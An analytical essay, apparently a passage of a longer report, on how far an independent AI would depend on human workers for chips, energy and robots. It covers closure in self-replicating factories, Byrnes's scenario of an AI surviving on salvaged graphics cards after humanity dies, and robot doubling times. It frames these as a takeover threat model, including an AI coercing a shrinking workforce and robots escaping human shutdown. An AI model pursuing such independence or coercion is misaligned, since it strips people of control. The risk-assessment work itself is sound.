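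Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, because ordinary quartz would contaminate the silicon. Two mines in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply 70 to 90% of the world's semiconductor-grade quartz, according to The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online book. A computer-controlled machine pulls a single large crystal from the molten silicon over a few days, and other machines saw it into wafers and polish them. People load and clean the furnaces and deal with crystals that don't grow properly.

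The lithography machines that print circuits on the wafers work largely by themselves, but building one takes a lot of skilled manual labour. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the most advanced ones, has 44,027 employees, according to a table in Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)*. It sells only a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year, so it has far fewer units over which to spread the cost of a robot than a car maker that builds hundreds of thousands of similar cars.

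Some of ASML's suppliers are just as specialised. The Machine Behind AI reports that the optics come from Zeiss, which gets the special glass it needs from Schott. An AI that could run a chip factory would still be some way from making the equipment inside it.

### Inside a chip factory

At TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, wafers travel overhead between machines in sealed pods, so nobody has to carry them. Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026) reports that the site has about 700 of these pods. The site also has about 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff.

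Some technicians look after the transport system. TSMC's *Entry, AMHS Technician* lists two to four months of training, with possible 12-hour and night shifts. *Arizona won over the chips industry* (Hupka, 2025) describes an equipment technician who installs parts, cleans machines and makes sure that wafers are in the right position. Another technician, who spoke to ABC15, uses a scope to check the masks, the plates that carry the circuit patterns.

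In a conversation with Cotra, Lee guessed that chip factories still need night staff mainly because machines sometimes break. Most of these jobs fit that guess, although checking a wafer's position sounds routine.

TSMC employs more than 90,000 people, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. TSMC reports that its factories had the capacity to process more than 17 million wafers in 2025. That is roughly 190 per employee, including researchers and office workers. The factories made 12,682 products for 534 customers. An AI that needed only a few chip designs could drop most of those products and much of the engineering they require, so it would probably need fewer workers than TSMC has today.

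In the next stage, packaging, machines cut the wafers into chips and mount processors and memory close together on a shared base. Human hands aren't accurate enough for this work. People supply the materials, investigate defects and switch the lines from one product to another. ASE, the largest packaging specialist, employs tens of thousands of people, although AI chips are only part of its business.

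### Power stations, power lines and data centres

Solar farms, wind farms and many hydroelectric dams run for long periods with nobody on site, and crews visit to maintain them. A gas-fired power station typically has a few dozen staff, and a nuclear one has hundreds. An AI could choose the kinds of power plant that need the least attention, but it would still have to make the panels and turbines.

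Automatic switches on the grid can cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second and often restore the supply by another route, but they can't put a fallen line back up. Workers still wind many of the coils in large transformers by hand, and a replacement transformer can take years to arrive.

Building a data centre takes far more people than running one. A large site may need thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other builders at the peak of construction, then a few hundred staff to run it. An AI that kept making more copies of itself would always need builders. Robots might take over the heavy part of this work fairly early. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which is about space settlements, predicts that robots will be able to put up solar arrays, tanks and imported reactors well before they can make the active components.

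### Lights-out factories

A "lights-out" factory can run in the dark because nobody works on the production line, but it still has staff. In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots with almost no human intervention. Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that FANUC expected to produce about $70 million worth of goods in the first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million worth within five years with 200. That was less than a tenth of the usual workforce for such a factory. Output per person would more than double, but the plant would still need more staff as it grew.

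FANUC's factories are the best-known examples of lights-out production. They can run for weeks with nobody on the line, but the company employs thousands of people.

A Japanese government study in the 1970s described a hypothetical factory where ten people would do the work of about 750. It would run day and night, make about 2,000 different parts, and eventually be able to diagnose its own faults, expand and reproduce itself. The factory would need almost 99% fewer workers, but if it couldn't keep producing without the remaining ten, it wouldn't have reached adequacy, the earliest of Cotra's stages.

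### What the Arizona factories suggest about tacit knowledge

The last ten workers are especially hard to replace if nobody has written down what they know. That is why Lee thinks restarting the world's chip factories could take decades if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines behind. Nobody can test this directly, but chip makers attempt something easier whenever they build a factory in a new country, because they bring some of the experts along with the machines and manuals.

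TSMC, the world's leading chip maker, chose Phoenix for its first advanced American factory in 2020. *Process Technician* (2026), a TSMC job advertisement, says production began in the first half of 2025 and a second factory is expected to be operating in 2028. TSMC therefore needed about five years to start production, even with plenty of money and its own experts. It spent much of that time putting up the building and installing the machines, which the people in Lee's story wouldn't have to do.

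Finding staff was difficult too. Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) reported that the area didn't have nearly enough qualified people for the company's planned growth. TSMC could send experienced teams from Taiwan, but it had 24 factories under construction and had already deployed almost every team it could move, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. The shortage of these teams would matter less if manuals could replace their experience. AI Impacts notes that chip engineers pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have found that knowledge hard to copy.

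With a teacher, though, people can learn some of these jobs quickly. Hupka's technician previously served burgers and worked in an Amazon warehouse. AZ Big Media's *TSMC Arizona preparing workers for a chips future* describes apprenticeships that combine classes with supervised work, and says the company is on course to double its Arizona workforce. The people in Lee's story would already have complete factories but nobody to teach them, so a restart could take less time than TSMC needed in Arizona, or much more.

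TSMC's shortage of experienced teams makes it more plausible that companies will train AI on this work, as Cotra expects. The company could copy a trained AI to all 24 construction sites, while an experienced team can be in only one country at a time. Collier pointed out that companies would gain less from training AI to produce many of the thousands of things a chip factory depends on. Cotra is counting on general-purpose robots for those.

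Cotra also expects AI to learn by trial and error, but trials in a chip factory are slow because an advanced wafer takes around three months to process. An AI that had to wait for the finished chips before each new attempt would get about four attempts a year.

Engineers avoid some of this waiting by testing a few steps at a time and running many variations side by side. An AI with the old factory's records might also need few attempts. Restarting a single factory therefore probably wouldn't take decades, at least for an AI that learns as well as a good engineer, but it would probably take much longer than a few weeks. The factory's suppliers would also have to restart, and if they took too long, the factory would run out of parts and materials.

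### Machines that make their own parts

An AI with all the necessary skills would still need an industry that could make everything it used. The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to seriously study how a machine might reproduce itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine he imagined, which operates in a "sea" of spare parts. It follows instructions on a tape to build a duplicate of itself, picking up parts until it finds the one it needs and joining them one by one. It then copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on.

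How impressive it is for robots to build robots depends on how finished the parts are when they start. If a robot is complete except for a fuse, another robot can "reproduce" by putting the fuse in. Today's robot factories are somewhere between that case and full reproduction. At UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, robots install components in other robots, but they don't make the chips. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, 2026) notes that even robots assembled in the United States get most of their motors, sensors and wiring from abroad.

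A self-reproducing system's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. In a 1980 NASA summer study (report edited by Freitas and Gilbreath), a team designed a self-reproducing factory for the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would land, mine the lunar soil, run on solar power and make another 100 tons of machinery a year. The team found no fundamental reason why such a factory couldn't reproduce itself completely.

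To find out whether a design has full closure, engineers would list the parts of every machine and check whether the factory could make each part, in large enough numbers and fast enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that the factory must also make every tool it uses to make the parts. Engineers would fill each gap by adding a machine, but that machine's own parts may create more gaps.

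If making each part requires m new parts on average, the full list of parts is 1 + m + m² + … times as long as the original. If m is 0.5, the list doubles in length, and if m is 0.9, it becomes ten times as long. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. We know the list can be finite because people and machines together already make every kind of machine in the world economy. But Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

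### The last few per cent

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had suggested that factories could reach 90 to 96% closure, although these factories would make other products rather than copies of themselves. Earth would supply the remaining 4 to 10% as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

If a system makes a share c of its own mass, each kilogram of new machinery contains 1 − c kilograms of imports. The output that one kilogram of imports can support is therefore

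1/(1 − c) kilograms.

This comes to 10 kg at 90% closure, 25 kg at 96% and 100 kg at 99%.

High closure helps a system grow, but only until its imported parts run out. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes robots that build more robots, using local material for 95 to 99% of each one, and a spacecraft that carries enough vitamin parts (those the robots can't make) for 3,000 robots. Starting from a single robot, the population would use up that supply in fewer than 12 doublings. Sending twice as many parts would allow only one more doubling. An AI that stockpiled chips before losing its human suppliers would face the same limit if it tried to grow, although the stock would last longer if it used the chips only as replacements.

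Chips are the hardest imported part to replace with local production because they weigh almost nothing but take an enormous amount of equipment to make. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello et al., 2016) plans a lunar industry that first imports complete machines, then boxes of electronics, and then only chips. The industry builds lithography machines in its fourth generation and makes its own chips in its fifth. Making chips from the start would mean launching heavy equipment and devoting much of the young industry to it. But within a few decades, the industry would need so many chips that importing them would cost too much.

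Metzger and colleagues expect that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. They support this with little more than the general trend in robotics and the optimism of experts such as Moravec, whose predicted general-purpose robots are already behind schedule.

Mass is also a poor measure of what a factory lacks. A factory could make 99.9% of its own mass and still produce no working robots if it couldn't make the chips that control them. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* therefore applies the test to each class of component separately, so that a surplus of steel can't make up for a shortage of electronics or actuators.

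Raw materials also become harder to get as a factory approaches full closure. The NASA team calculated that a lunar factory could reach over 90% closure by processing between 2 and 14 kg of soil for each kilogram of machinery. Full closure would take 45 kg for a design that used 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 kg for one that used the same 84 elements as American industry. This would be much easier on Earth, where ores contain rare elements in concentrated form.

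Designers of self-reproducing machines often avoid these problems by keeping the machines simple. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) recommends common minerals and simple designs. The asteroid robots would use gears, springs and cams for control, since electronics require very pure materials and micrometre precision. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes bringing the complicated components from Earth. An AI could perhaps give its mining robots mechanical controls, but the AI runs on some of the most complicated chips in the world.

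An AI on Earth would have a big advantage over a lunar factory because it wouldn't have to launch its equipment, which could therefore be as heavy as today's. If it took over existing industry, it would start with every kind of machine it needed and would mainly lack the workers' labour.

### How many people AI depends on

The closure formula also applies to labour. If machines took over 99% of the work that people now do in the AI production chain, each remaining person could support 100 times as much output. A company might well keep those people and expand, as Lee expects. In 1982, Freitas and Gilbreath similarly expected that some tasks would prove harder to automate than people assumed, and that humans would go on doing them for a long time for economic reasons.

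Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of workers, but nobody has checked this by mapping the supply chain in detail. TSMC and ASML together employ roughly 135,000 people, less than 1% of her total even if it is only 20 million. If she is right, nearly everyone AI depends on works elsewhere, such as in mines, power companies, construction firms and the suppliers' own suppliers.

The answer also depends on how one counts workers. A copper mine with 1,000 workers might sell 1% of its copper to the AI industry. Counted in proportion to sales, AI depends on ten of those workers. But ten people couldn't run the mine, so if AI had no other source of copper, it might depend on several hundred. The proportional method measures how much labour AI uses, while counting the workers needed to keep the mine running comes closer to Cotra's question of how many people could drop dead without affecting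 the AIs.

The table assumes that the true figure is 20 million and that the number of people needed rises in proportion to output. It shows how many people the chain would still need as machines took over more of the work.

| Share of today's human work that machines take over | People needed at today's output | People needed at ten times today's output |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 million | 20 million |
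| 99% | 200,000 | 2 million |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 20,000 |

When output grows, these industries can automate much of their work without employing fewer people. If machines took over 90% of the work while output rose tenfold, AI would depend on as many people as before.

Cotra wants to track how many workers these industries need because the fewer they need, the easier it would be for an AI to coerce or win over enough people. In the table, the number falls to a few thousand only when machines do 99.99% of the work and output hasn't grown. A workforce of 2,000 would average about five people per site in Globaia's atlas, which supports Lee's doubts about so small a workforce.

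*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) points out that dependence on human-controlled resources can decline gradually as machines make more of what they need. There may be no obvious moment when the number of people still needed becomes dangerously low, so it makes sense to start counting early. A useful count would also record what those people know, because an AI could direct almost anyone through an earpiece to carry boxes, but it couldn't easily replace the people who make the optics for ASML's machines.

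## How much computing power and electricity an independent AI would need

How much of the production chain an AI needs depends largely on how much hardware it runs on. If a capable AI needs a large data centre, it depends on a fragile supply of chips and on a few sites that are easy to find. Epoch AI locates such sites with satellite images and building permits, and can estimate their power from visible cooling equipment. An AI that fits on one ordinary graphics card could run in any house with a solar panel, and might keep running on salvaged parts for decades.

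### The case for a single graphics card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues that an AI able to do original science as well as John von Neumann could probably run on a gaming PC. His estimates assume that people have widely known how to build such an AI for three years. He gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC from January 2023 with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

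Byrnes uses the human brain to estimate how much computing is enough for human-level intelligence. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells, and he estimates that each carries a signal every one to ten seconds. At one calculation per signal, that is at most 10¹⁴ calculations a second. An RTX 4090 graphics card can do about 8 × 10¹³.

Byrnes thinks the real requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he admits he can't justify that number. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, which takes far more work. Software that uses the brain's methods without imitating its cells should save effort in the same way. Byrnes also gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990s games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Home computers running at 25 megahertz could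 play its games well enough, but a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to get one working on a 3,000-megahertz machine.

Memory is a weaker part of the argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes (GB). After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to about 100 GB but kept his odds the same. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so an AI that needed 100 GB would have to fetch most of its knowledge from slower memory elsewhere in the PC. That may be tolerable, since people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

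Byrnes's biggest worry is that researchers will miss some principle that makes brains efficient and will make up for it with far more hardware. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, even though their question set a lower bar for the AI's abilities. At that rate, each mind would need several thousand RTX 4090s. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky has said that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 1982 computer chip. Byrnes doubts this because that chip could use only 16 megabytes of memory.

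### Rebuilding industry from scrap

Byrnes cares about hardware size partly because of a scenario he uses when arguing about whether an AI could survive alone. In it, everyone on Earth dies, leaving an AI as clever as von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and one or two crude robots that it controls remotely. The robots search houses for graphics cards and more solar panels, and each working set runs another copy of the AI. They also build another robot out of car parts and other scrap. The robots multiply from two to four to eight, and when one breaks, another repairs it.

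The robots wouldn't have to be good. Byrnes points to fingerless robots that students built for $20,000, which can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when a person steers them. Solar panels last about 30 years, and he expects chips to last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust, so the AI could have decades to learn how to make replacements.

An independent AI could also choose an easier way to make chips. The chip industry has spent decades reducing costs, and Byrnes thinks a supply chain designed for simplicity would look very different. He considers existing machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons far easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines, but they are so slow that no company would use them for mass production. An AI with no competitors could make up for their slowness by filling square kilometres of warehouses with them.

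One critic objected that the power grid would collapse within days and the AI would have no electricity after two weeks. Byrnes replied that he had put a solar panel in the story for this reason. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but he thinks a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and the panel's own electronics. The critic then agreed that an AI that didn't rely on the grid could rebuild industry, though painfully and slowly.

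Simple arithmetic supports Byrnes on this point. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so the whole PC might need 600 watts. In a sunny place, ordinary solar panels produce around 30 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so about 20 square metres, or roughly ten rooftop panels, would be enough. An electric car's battery could run the PC overnight, or the AI could switch itself off until morning.

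Wear is a more serious problem. Another critic suspected that each generation of robots made from scrap would be less reliable and less precise than the one before, and that the work would wear out the builders. If so, the robots might never reach the point of making chips. Byrnes agrees that a single robot wouldn't achieve much. An AI that began with a thousand factory-made robots would have a much better chance, because it could lose some and keep going.

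The scenario also depends on crude robots doing difficult work, such as rewinding a motor or assembling a vacuum chamber, which is very different from cooking a meal by remote control. Even if electron-beam machines are easier to build, they still need pure silicon, clean chemicals and precise parts, each of which has its own supply chain. Byrnes makes a good case that a small AI could keep running for a long time, but the claim that it could rebuild a chip industry is much more speculative.

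### How long chips last

AI Impacts puts a graphics chip's lifetime at five to seven years, which seems to contradict Byrnes's "decades". In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI calls the exact lifetimes controversial and thinks many AI chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. AI Impacts and Byrnes could both be right, for different kinds of use. Data centres run their chips hard and have a financial reason to replace them when better ones appear. A chip that runs cool and has no replacement could stay in use much longer, though nobody has run a modern AI chip for thirty years.

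The disagreement over how long cards last hardly matters for a very small AI. If a card lasts only five years in use and spares keep well in storage, an AI that runs on one card at a time would need six to last thirty years. An AI that runs on 10,000 at a time would need 60,000, and it would also have to maintain the cooling, networking and power supply that so many cards require.

An independent AI would have plenty of graphics cards to use. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, even before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Few were as powerful as the RTX 4090, which had sold about 130,000 when Byrnes wrote. Still, if one such card is enough to run one copy of the AI, thousands of copies could probably run for decades. They would not be self-sufficient by Cotra's definition unless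 they eventually learned to make chips.

### What today's models run on

Existing models need more than one gaming card but far less than a data centre. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines the requirements of Kimi K2.6, which in May 2026 was the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Its trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, take up 500 GB at half a byte each, so it would take 21 RTX 4090 gaming cards just to hold them.

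Companies would normally run a model like Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which has 13,400 GB of memory. Three of those chips could hold the model, with a little room for the text it was working on. The full rack can produce an estimated 400,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, because it reads the parameters from memory once and uses them for hundreds of users at the same time. An AI running alone on three chips would still work, but it would lose most of that efficiency.

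Giant data centres exist to train models and serve millions of people, so an AI that had finished training and had no customers wouldn't need one. Kimi K2.6 doesn't match von Neumann's intellect, however, and newer models are already more capable. Byrnes's estimate is about a kind of AI that didn't exist when he made the estimate.

The trend is in his favour. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that drop comes from cheaper chips and lower prices, so the hardware requirement has probably fallen more slowly. His 75% still seems high for a design that depends on discoveries nobody has made, but fitting a capable AI in one cabinet no longer requires new discoveries.

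### From megawatts to workers

A single cabinet can't run an economy, so an AI would need many more chips to do more than keep itself running. Companies are installing chips quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026. A Russian-language article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains that this capacity is the number of agents the chips could serve at once when each has a long text in memory. It therefore depends on fast memory as well as fast calculation. In one check against a real model, Nvidia's GB300 chips achieved only about half the predicted output. The latest chip generation brought an eightfold gain, but Epoch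 AI expects the next to bring only about a 2.2-fold gain and growth to slow as a result.

All of this growth comes from factories that people run. If those people disappeared, the AI would still have a large stock of chips, but the stock would shrink every year.

In September 2026, the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts of IT power (power for the computing hardware, excluding cooling). By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle, a site that Amazon and Anthropic share, ahead at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The world had the equivalent of over 15 million H100s in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents,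 Epoch AI finds* (2026), so even the largest site has less than 5% of the total.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* converts computing capacity into a number of digital workers. It estimates how many tokens OpenAI's chips can produce in a day and divides that by the number of tokens that correspond to a person's working day. The table applies the same method to New Carlisle.

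| Step | Assumption | Result for New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output | 480,000 H100s' worth of chips produce about 19 trillion tokens a day with a model like GPT-5 | About 28 trillion tokens |
| Workers, judged by thinking speed | A person thinks 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens | About 115 million |
| Workers, judged by software tasks | An AI uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of a programmer's work | 3.5 to 35 million |
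| Epoch AI's combined estimate, scaled up | 7 million workers for OpenAI, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million | About 10 million, with a range of 600,000 to 440 million |

At the same ratio, Colossus 2's 946 megawatts would support about nine million workers. Each would use around 100 watts, about as much as a human body.

The calculation assumes that the whole site runs models and trains none, that the AI can do the work, and that tokens are a reasonable measure of work. The last assumption is doubtful. More than 85% of the tokens that agents use on one large platform are text they have already processed and are rereading with little computation, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* says that the number of tokens per unit of useful work is poorly measured, and that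 energy could become a serious bottleneck if that number is high.

A different method gives a similar answer. If each worker needs Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ calculations a second, and the chips are as efficient as Epoch AI assumes, New Carlisle could support about 1.7 million workers. Even that many could direct a very large robot workforce, if directing a robot takes no more computing than office work.

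### A brain in the robot or in a building

Byrnes acknowledges that if each remote-controlled robot needed 10,000 high-end chips, his scenario would basically not work. To reduce the computing needed, he suggests a simple autopilot that handles ordinary movements and passes only difficult decisions to the AI. If each robot needed the AI 1% of the time, 10,000 chips could serve a hundred robots. Waymo already divides work between its cars and remote staff in much this way.

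Some decisions can't wait for a distant computer. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, and network equipment and the AI's own processing add more. If the total delay is 100 milliseconds, a glass that slips from a robot's hand will fall five centimetres before the robot can respond. A computer in the robot or very close to it therefore has to control balance and grip. A distant computer can still work out why a pump has failed, because that can wait a second or two.

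Remote control also requires a good connection. A robot with four cameras, each sending compressed video at 5 megabits a second, needs 20 megabits a second. A home Wi-Fi router could handle several such robots, which would be enough for Byrnes's scavengers. Ten thousand robots would need 200 gigabits a second, which is manageable over fibre in a factory but much harder by radio at a remote mine.

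A robot that carries its own AI avoids these problems but has to power it from its battery. A humanoid with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery and motors that use 400 watts on average would run for five hours. Adding a 100-watt chip would cut that to four hours, and an RTX 4090 at full power would cut it to less than two and a half. The three data-centre chips that could hold Kimi K2.6 use roughly 1.2 kilowatts each and would drain the battery in half an hour. For now, a mobile robot can carry a model that controls its movements but not a frontier model, which has to run in a building.

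In a conflict, people could stop robots that depended on a distant data centre by cutting cables, jamming radio signals or bombing the building. If Byrnes is right about the hardware, later robots could each carry a complete mind and keep working alone.

### Solar panels that repay their energy in days

An AI that kept a large data centre such as New Carlisle could need about 1.2 gigawatts of electricity at full load, including cooling. Supplying that with ordinary solar panels would take around 40 square kilometres of panels in a sunny place, plus storage for the night.

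In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder asks how quickly an economy with abundant robot labour could build such a supply. The limit depends on the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy that went into making it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if the economy spent all its energy on more panels, it could not double their number faster than

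shortest doubling time = 0.69 × payback time,

or about a week in this example. Today's solar power takes more than a year and a half to pay back in Binder's model, longer than any other sector.

Binder's main idea is to make solar panels lighter by not building them to last. A normal panel is heavy because it has to survive 25 years outdoors, but in an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only needs to last longer than it takes to replace. Robots would roll out a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre and fix it to the ground with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very well, would turn about 25% of the sunlight into electricity. Everything would last one year. The batteries would store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They would waste almost half the energy, but iron ore costs almost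 nothing.

The second column below counts only the energy needed to make and install the power system. The third also allows for building the factories and for the time materials spend in processing.

| Design | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Used on the spot, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
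| Sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Transport delays of up to twelve days at each stage would still leave the doubling time at about a month or less. Installation uses very little energy. Binder assumes that a one-kilowatt robot would take 24 hours to put up each tonne of a transmission tower, using less than 1% of the energy needed to make the steel. Materials wouldn't run short for a while. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, several times the world's present power use, and iodine is also available from seawater.

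Epoch AI knew of no other public attempt to work out in this much detail what an economy full of capable AI could build. The design relies on unproven parts. Researchers have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of the almost 9,000 hours in a year, and no company makes these perovskite panels on a large scale. But even if the payback time were five times as long as estimated, it would be far shorter than today's.

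Binder's panels would be a poor choice for an AI that only wanted to survive, because they last only a year. That suits an economy that is growing very fast, but if growth stopped, robots would have to replace the whole power supply every year. Byrnes's scavengers would do much better with the heavy panels already on people's roofs.

Cheap energy wouldn't be enough for rapid growth either. In Binder's model of today's economy with robots doing all the work, free energy would shorten the minimum doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks robots and chips could hold growth back more than energy does, since they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing.

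## How fast robots could build more robots

Robots can build a growing workforce of robots only if each one supplies more hours of labour over its working life than it takes to build and maintain a robot. The labour required includes mining the metal, making the motors and running the power stations, as well as assembling the robot.

Suppose a robot works h hours a year for L years and spends a share m of that time maintaining robots and other machines. If building a robot takes b hours of robot labour along the whole chain, the number of robots can grow only if

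(1 − m) × h × L > b.

The growth rate is (1 − m) × h/b − 1/L a year. The first term is the number of new robots each robot can build in a year, and 1/L is the share of robots that wear out each year. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a robot works 8,000 hours a year (h) and takes 8,000 hours to build (b).

| Working life | Time spent on maintenance | New robots each one can build | Number of robots |
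|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 4.5 | Doubles in 1 year |
| 2 years | 10% | 1.8 | Doubles in 1.7 years |
| 2 years | 40% | 1.2 | Doubles in 7 years |
| 1 year | 10% | 0.9 | Shrinks |

Cutting the robots' working life from five years to two adds only about nine months to the doubling time. But if robots that last two years also need four times as much maintenance, growth nearly stops, and robots that last one year can't replace themselves.

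Nobody knows the value of b, but today's prices allow a rough estimate. If a humanoid costs $100,000 and half of that pays for labour at $40 an hour, building it takes 1,250 hours of human work. The humanoids at ZhaoFeng's bearing factory take about two and a half times as long as a skilled worker. At that speed, a robot would need about 3,100 hours, or less than five months of working around the clock. A growing system would need more labour than this because it also has to build new factories. Even so, a robot that lasted a few years could probably meet the condition if it could do all the work, which today's robots can't.

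### Forethought's two estimates

If robots and factories could build more robots and factories without human labour, this might cause an "industrial explosion", in which growth keeps accelerating. Forethought describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robot factories run themselves, and finally very small machines do much of the building. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later than rapid progress in AI research and to go more slowly, partly because companies can copy an AI model instantly but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots.

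Forethought uses two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots would double when factories first began running without people. Both methods assume today's machines and plenty of AI able to control them.

One method asks how quickly factories could produce the equivalent of themselves. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital, such as buildings and machines, to add $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. If all that value took the form of new capital, matching the original stock would take

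5.4/2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Forethought's note gives both amounts in billions instead of trillions, which must be a slip but doesn't affect the ratio. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) lists manufacturing's value added in 2022 as $2,684.5 billion, or about $2.7 trillion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) gives $33.7 trillion for all private fixed assets except housing, so $5.4 trillion is a believable share for manufacturing.

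Forethought then shortens the two years to one or less. It accepts that the ratio ignores wages, which are roughly half the cost of producing machinery, but expects running factories day and night to offset this. Better management by AI could cut the time by a further factor of two to four.

The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes it would be twice as productive as the average worker, so it would do $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

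Five months is too short because a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of output. But if the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories has to double too, and the price of each year's robots has to cover about ten times as much factory cost. A robot's earnings would cover this higher price only with a doubling time of about 13 months if factory costs are a fifth of the original price, or about 19 months if they are half. Forethought estimates one to two years, partly because rushed construction costs more. It then lowers this to about a year because AI could replace the expensive human planning and design work that goes into a robot.

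Repairs could change this calculation. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* allows a third of a robot's price each year for maintenance, which would be $33,000 here and would hardly change the result. One reader thought this far too low. A car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and might need two new engines and three transmissions, so the reader suggested 220% of the price a year. The $100,000 robot would then earn only $20,000 a year after repairs, and would not pay for itself within the three years Todd assumes it lasts. If mass production cut the price to $10,000, repairs at the same rate would cost $22,000 a year, and the robot would pay for itself in under three weeks.

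Neither of Forethought's methods measures a system without people. The American factories employed millions of workers, and much of their output was food, medicine and fuel, which can't serve as machine tools. The ratio also leaves out wear and the capital in the mines and power stations that supplied the factories. The $240,000 in the payback calculation is what employers pay people for the same work today. That price would fall if robots became plentiful, and nobody would pay it in a world without people. The speed at which robots could build more robots there would depend on how much steel, wiring and machining an hour of robot labour could produce, which wages don't measure.

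One of Forethought's simplifications makes its estimated growth too slow. If each new factory starts producing as soon as it is finished, growth compounds, and a ratio of 2.1 years gives a doubling time of about 17 months. "About a year" is therefore a reasonable guess, but these two methods give it little support.

### Following the whole supply chain

Binder avoids several of these problems in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The calculation starts with American input-output tables, which show what 398 industries buy from one another. Binder adds figures for how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, then replaces the workers with robots and computers. A method invented by von Neumann then gives the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made.

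The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds a complication to the one above it.

| What the model includes | Factories run day and night, with stops for maintenance | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
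| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

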